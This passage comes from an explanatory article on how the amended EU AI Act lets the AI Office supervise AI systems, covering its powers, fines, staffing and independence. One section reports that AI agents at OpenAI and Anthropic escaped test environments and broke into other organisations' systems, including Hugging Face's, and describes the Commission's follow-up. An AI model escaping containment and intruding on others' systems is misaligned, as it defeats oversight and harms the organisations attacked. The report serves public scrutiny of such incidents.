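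The best defence of this boundary is that it reflects who has the information a supervisor needs. A company that makes both the model and the system can explain both, so one authority can question it about both. The start-up may know little about the model it rents, so a central supervisor would still have to question the model maker. The legal duties are also the same for both tools, so having different supervisors matters only if the authorities interpret or enforce those duties differently.

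That could easily happen, because the start-up's product depends on its model as much as the model maker's product does, and the start-up's national supervisor may find it harder to investigate the model. Central supervision makes enforcement more consistent across one company's products, but may make it less consistent across competing products.

Germany's own suggestion was narrower. Apart from large platforms, it wanted the AI Office to oversee systems from providers of models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, except where Annex I covered the system. The Office's role would still have depended on who the developer was, but it would have been limited to a small number of companies with products used across Europe. The EDPB and EDPS also wanted the law to specify which types of model bring a system under the AI Office's supervision. The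 final text refers to general-purpose models without distinguishing between types.

The AI Office's share may therefore grow. The Netherlands expected this because smaller organisations would find it easier to train general-purpose models, while Poland expected it if a few large model providers came to dominate the market. Both could be right, because the share depends on how many companies build products on their own models, and that number can rise whether the market has many providers or few.

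### Are the national authorities ready?

Many countries were late in designating their authorities, although the amending regulation does not include a count. In February 2026, more than six months after the deadline, Ireland was still asking the other governments to consider a German suggestion to extend that deadline or delay infringement proceedings against countries that had missed it.

Late designation of national authorities strengthens the case for central supervision of the systems the AI Office now covers. Central supervision doesn't help with the start-up's hiring tool or the hospital, which remain national responsibilities even where no authority is ready to supervise them.

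The AI Office also relies on national authorities, which must help it with inspections and other measures on their territory. Sweden warned that requests for help could take staff away from an authority's own work. It asked for a right to refuse them under clearly defined conditions, similar to the right in the EU's general rules on market surveillance. The legislators did not add such a right to Article 75.

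## What can the AI Office do to a company, and is it equipped to do it?

The AI Office can make a company hand over information, inspect its offices in the EU, order it to change an AI system or take it off the market, and fine it up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. The Office may not have enough staff to do this often. All the formal steps reported by early December 2026 were questions to companies about their models, not their AI systems.

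The Commission's proposal would have given the AI Office exclusive competence but left its enforcement powers to be defined in a later implementing act. The Commission would therefore have drafted the rules for its own investigations. The final law defines those powers in Articles 75a to 75c and adds safeguards for companies in Article 75d.

The Council pressed for limits. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that the member states' draft of February 2026 gave the Commission less flexibility, as governments tried to balance European autonomy with national safeguards. In recital 33, the European Parliament and Council say they needed to specify "certain essential elements" of the Office's powers. EU legislators must settle the essential elements of a law themselves, and a power to search offices and impose fines of hundreds of millions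 of euros is plausibly one of them. The recital also bars the Office from using a more general power to avoid a limit on a specific one.

The change also helps the AI Office. Under the proposal, national authorities could have lost their competence while the Office was still waiting for the implementing act. Now the Commission has only procedural details left to settle, such as how companies get access to the case file.

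### From a suspicion to a decision

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of EUR 10 billion sells a telephone assistant built on its own AI model. Clinics use it to book appointments, and several people in Portugal complain that they thought they were talking to a person. The AI Act requires the company to design the assistant so that callers know it is a machine. The Portuguese authority cannot enforce this rule against the company, because only the AI Office has the power to do so.

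The authority can send the Office a reasoned request if it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion. The request must name the company, describe the facts and identify the provisions that the company may have broken. It goes through Portugal's single point of contact. Every member state has to designate one, which could be an obstacle in some countries. Only eight had notified the Commission of a contact point by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

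Article 75a also lets an authority that only has "reason to suspect" a breach ask the Office to assess the matter, but it sets no deadline for the Office to reply. The Office must answer a formal request within four months. If it takes the case, it must keep the contact point informed of major developments, but it has no deadline for finishing.

The callers can also complain to the Office directly. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, they must give their names, but people who work with the provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. The Office can also act on its own initiative.

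The Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it can open an investigation, and it must notify the company. It may request information even before opening one. The company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. If the Office makes the request by formal decision, the company must reply. The Office can also order the model maker to give it access to the telephone assistant, explain how it works and keep any relevant data.

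If the documents are not enough, officials can inspect the company's premises in the EU. They may copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the Office suspects the company. The judge cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's file.

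The AI Office can enter premises only within the EU. If a model maker keeps its engineers and records in California, the Office has to rely on remote inspections, orders for information and the threat of fines.

If the Office finds that the assistant never identifies itself as a machine, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. The company can defend itself and see the file, except for confidential information, internal documents and the Office's correspondence with national authorities.

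At any point in the proceedings, the company might offer to add a spoken notice to the start of every call. The Office can make this commitment binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitment, the facts change materially or the company supplied misleading information. A binding commitment would solve the callers' problem fairly quickly, but other companies might learn less about what the law requires than from a full decision.

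If the Office finds the offer inadequate, it can adopt a decision of non-compliance, set a deadline for correcting the assistant and impose a fine. It can also restrict the assistant or withdraw it from the market, after notifying the authorities in the countries concerned. It may also charge the company for the investigation.

The model maker can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

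### How large can the fines be?

The AI Office applies the AI Act's general ceilings on fines. *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) sets these out as a percentage of worldwide annual turnover or a fixed sum. For a large company, the higher of the two applies, which at a turnover of EUR 10 billion is always the percentage.

| Breach | Ceiling | At EUR 10 billion turnover |
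|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 7% or EUR 35 million | EUR 700 million |
| Most other breaches, including the missing notice | 3% or EUR 15 million | EUR 300 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | 1% or EUR 7.5 million | EUR 100 million |
| Continued refusal to comply with certain decisions | 5% of average daily turnover for each day | About EUR 1.37 million a day |

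The daily figure comes from dividing the annual turnover by 365:

EUR 10 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ EUR 1.37 million

The Office can use these periodic payments to force a company to answer questions, admit inspectors, keep its commitments or correct its system. After 219 days at the maximum rate, the model maker would owe as much as the highest possible fine for the missing notice.

The wording of this ceiling is clumsy. The limit is 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" for the previous financial year, "per day". Read literally, this could allow 5% of *annual* turnover for every day of delay, or EUR 500 million a day for a company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion. PPC Land takes it to mean average daily turnover. That is almost certainly right, because the payments must be proportionate, and on the literal reading two days of delay would cost more than the maximum fine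 for a prohibited practice.

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum. The amending regulation extends this to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. The ceilings are a poor guide to the fine in a typical case. If the model maker added the missing notice after the first letter, a fine anywhere near EUR 300 million would be hard to justify.

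### Can the AI Office fine a company for neglecting AI literacy?

The AI Office can probably fine a company for breaching the AI literacy duty in Article 4. A national authority needs a basis in national law for such a fine, but Article 75c(4)(a) lets the AI Office fine the infringement of "any applicable provision", expressly including provisions that the list of fineable breaches in Article 99(4) leaves out. On its face, this covers Article 4, and the maximum fine for the model maker would be EUR 300 million. No court has confirmed this reading.

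The literacy duty can relate to a particular AI system, because Article 4 covers staff who deal with "the operation and use of AI systems". A company could still object that the duty concerns staff, while the Office enforces only obligations "in relation to" the AI systems it supervises. That objection has some merit, but the Office can probably act if untrained employees of the model maker run its telephone assistant. If the same employees use translation software from an unrelated start-up, a national authority is normally responsible. One company's training programme could therefore have two supervisors with different powers to penalise gaps in it.

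The legislators probably wanted to close the gaps in Article 99(4) generally and were not thinking of literacy. A large fine is unlikely, since Article 4 now requires only supportive measures. But the clause also applies to small companies. A start-up with a turnover of EUR 2 million that sells a chatbot built on its own model could be fined up to EUR 60,000 for not training its staff, while a start-up that uses another company's model might risk only a warning from its national authority.

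### Who checks high-risk systems before they go on sale?

Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before a company may sell them. The proposal would have let the Commission carry out these assessments itself for systems the AI Office supervises. Under the final Article 75, the AI Office is responsible for the assessments, but the Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, the organisations that member states designate to assess products. A notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays it directly. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly.

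Using notified bodies is an improvement because it reduces a conflict of interest. If the Commission had approved a system itself and the system later turned out to break the law, the AI Office would have had to investigate its own institution's mistake. Some conflict remains because the Commission is still formally responsible. Using notified bodies also spares the Office work that would have required more specialists.

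Few outside assessments may be needed. According to recital 43, biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that can currently require one. For example, a model maker might build a system on its own model to recognise customers' emotions from their voices. Even for biometric systems, a provider that fully applies harmonised standards may instead assess the system itself. The requirement takes effect in December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties for Annex III systems.

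### What has the AI Office enforced so far?

The AI Office can already enforce several duties on AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the rules that became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Companies must tell chatbot users that they are dealing with AI, label deepfakes, and add machine-detectable marks to AI-generated content. The Office can also enforce the ban on practices such as harmful manipulation.

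Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. The new bans on AI tools that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect the same day. The literacy duty has applied since February 2025.

The publicly known enforcement has instead concerned general-purpose models, for which the Office has separate powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

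During the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In October, the Commission sent requests to both companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

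The Commission could open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act generally exempts research and testing before release. Stanciuc's report suggests that treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly could get around this exemption. The exemption covers systems as well as models, so the same problem could arise if an unreleased chatbot caused harm.

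Four months without a public case about an AI system does not show that the Office is neglecting its new task. The European Commission's published guidance says that the Office's first choice for checking model providers is "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses problems with a company. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) notes that these talks may intensify. It also notes that the EU's data protection board and its fundamental rights agency have called for strong enforcement. Large cases are also slow. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first formal proceedings in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later.

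### Does it have enough people?

In its proposal, the European Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time posts to supervise the additional systems and run a sandbox, a scheme in which companies can test new AI under official supervision. It planned to move existing staff into 15 of these posts, leaving 38 to fill. It also said member states would save money because they would no longer supervise these systems.

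*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people when enforcement began. The proposal had the same number of posts, so these are probably the same ones, but McNeil describes their job more broadly, as monitoring AI companies.

Critics often cite a different figure, such as the 36 people that Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts in the unit that evaluates models. A New York Times article summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) puts the AI safety unit at about 40 people and says limited staff and money hamper enforcement. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from a Czech website, treats the 36 as the EU's entire inspection team and reports that eight think tanks want 160 people by 2030. Treating the 36 as the whole team makes the shortage look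 worse than it is, since other staff and the national authorities also enforce the Act. The size of the model evaluation unit is also a poor guide to how many people supervise chatbots and hiring tools.

Even 53 people would be few for that work. PPC Land names 11 designated services whose AI systems the Office supervises, including Facebook, YouTube and Google Search, and the Commission has since designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Split equally, 53 people would be between four and five for each of these 12 services. Each service may contain many AI systems, and the Office must also supervise model makers' products outside these services.

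How much this matters depends on the breach. An official can call the telephone assistant to check whether it identifies itself. To find out whether a hiring tool disadvantages older applicants, the Office would need data, repeated tests and people who can interpret the results. An open letter described in Uuk's November newsletter similarly asks the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report about their models, because the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations.

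National authorities may lend the AI Office investigators, and it can appoint outside experts and auditors. It also has a lead scientific adviser and can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts. Coordination within the Commission may need to improve. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface whose analysis appears in Uuk's October newsletter, recommends that the AI Office and the team enforcing the Digital Services Act connect their risk assessments of ChatGPT.

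The amending regulation adds a promise of "adequate resources" for the AI Office in Article 64(3), but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". It sets no minimum number of staff, so the Office still depends on the EU's annual budget negotiations. The Office can recover the costs of investigating companies that broke the rules, but the fines go into the general EU budget.

### Can a political Commission enforce the rules impartially?

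The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. A fine against an American chatbot maker would therefore come from the institution that negotiates trade with the United States and wants to attract AI investment. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and without bias, but Articles 75a to 75d contain no similar clause for the AI Office.

The AI Office could face outside pressure. McNeil notes that large EU fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump. The New York Times reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had yet to decide whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

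Some of the criticism comes from the Commission's own political allies. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the original AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

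Virkkunen replied to American opposition by saying the EU would keep enforcing its rules. According to McNeil, the EU fined large technology companies billions of euros in the week before enforcement of the AI Act began. These fines suggest that the Commission is willing to anger Washington at least some of the time.

Pressure could also lead the Office to let talks with a company drag on or to accept a weak commitment, which would be harder to notice than a refusal to fine. The Office must publish binding commitments and decisions of non-compliance, so outsiders can judge those. But this duty does not cover informal dialogues, and if the Office settles a problem in one, the public may never learn what the company did or agreed to change.
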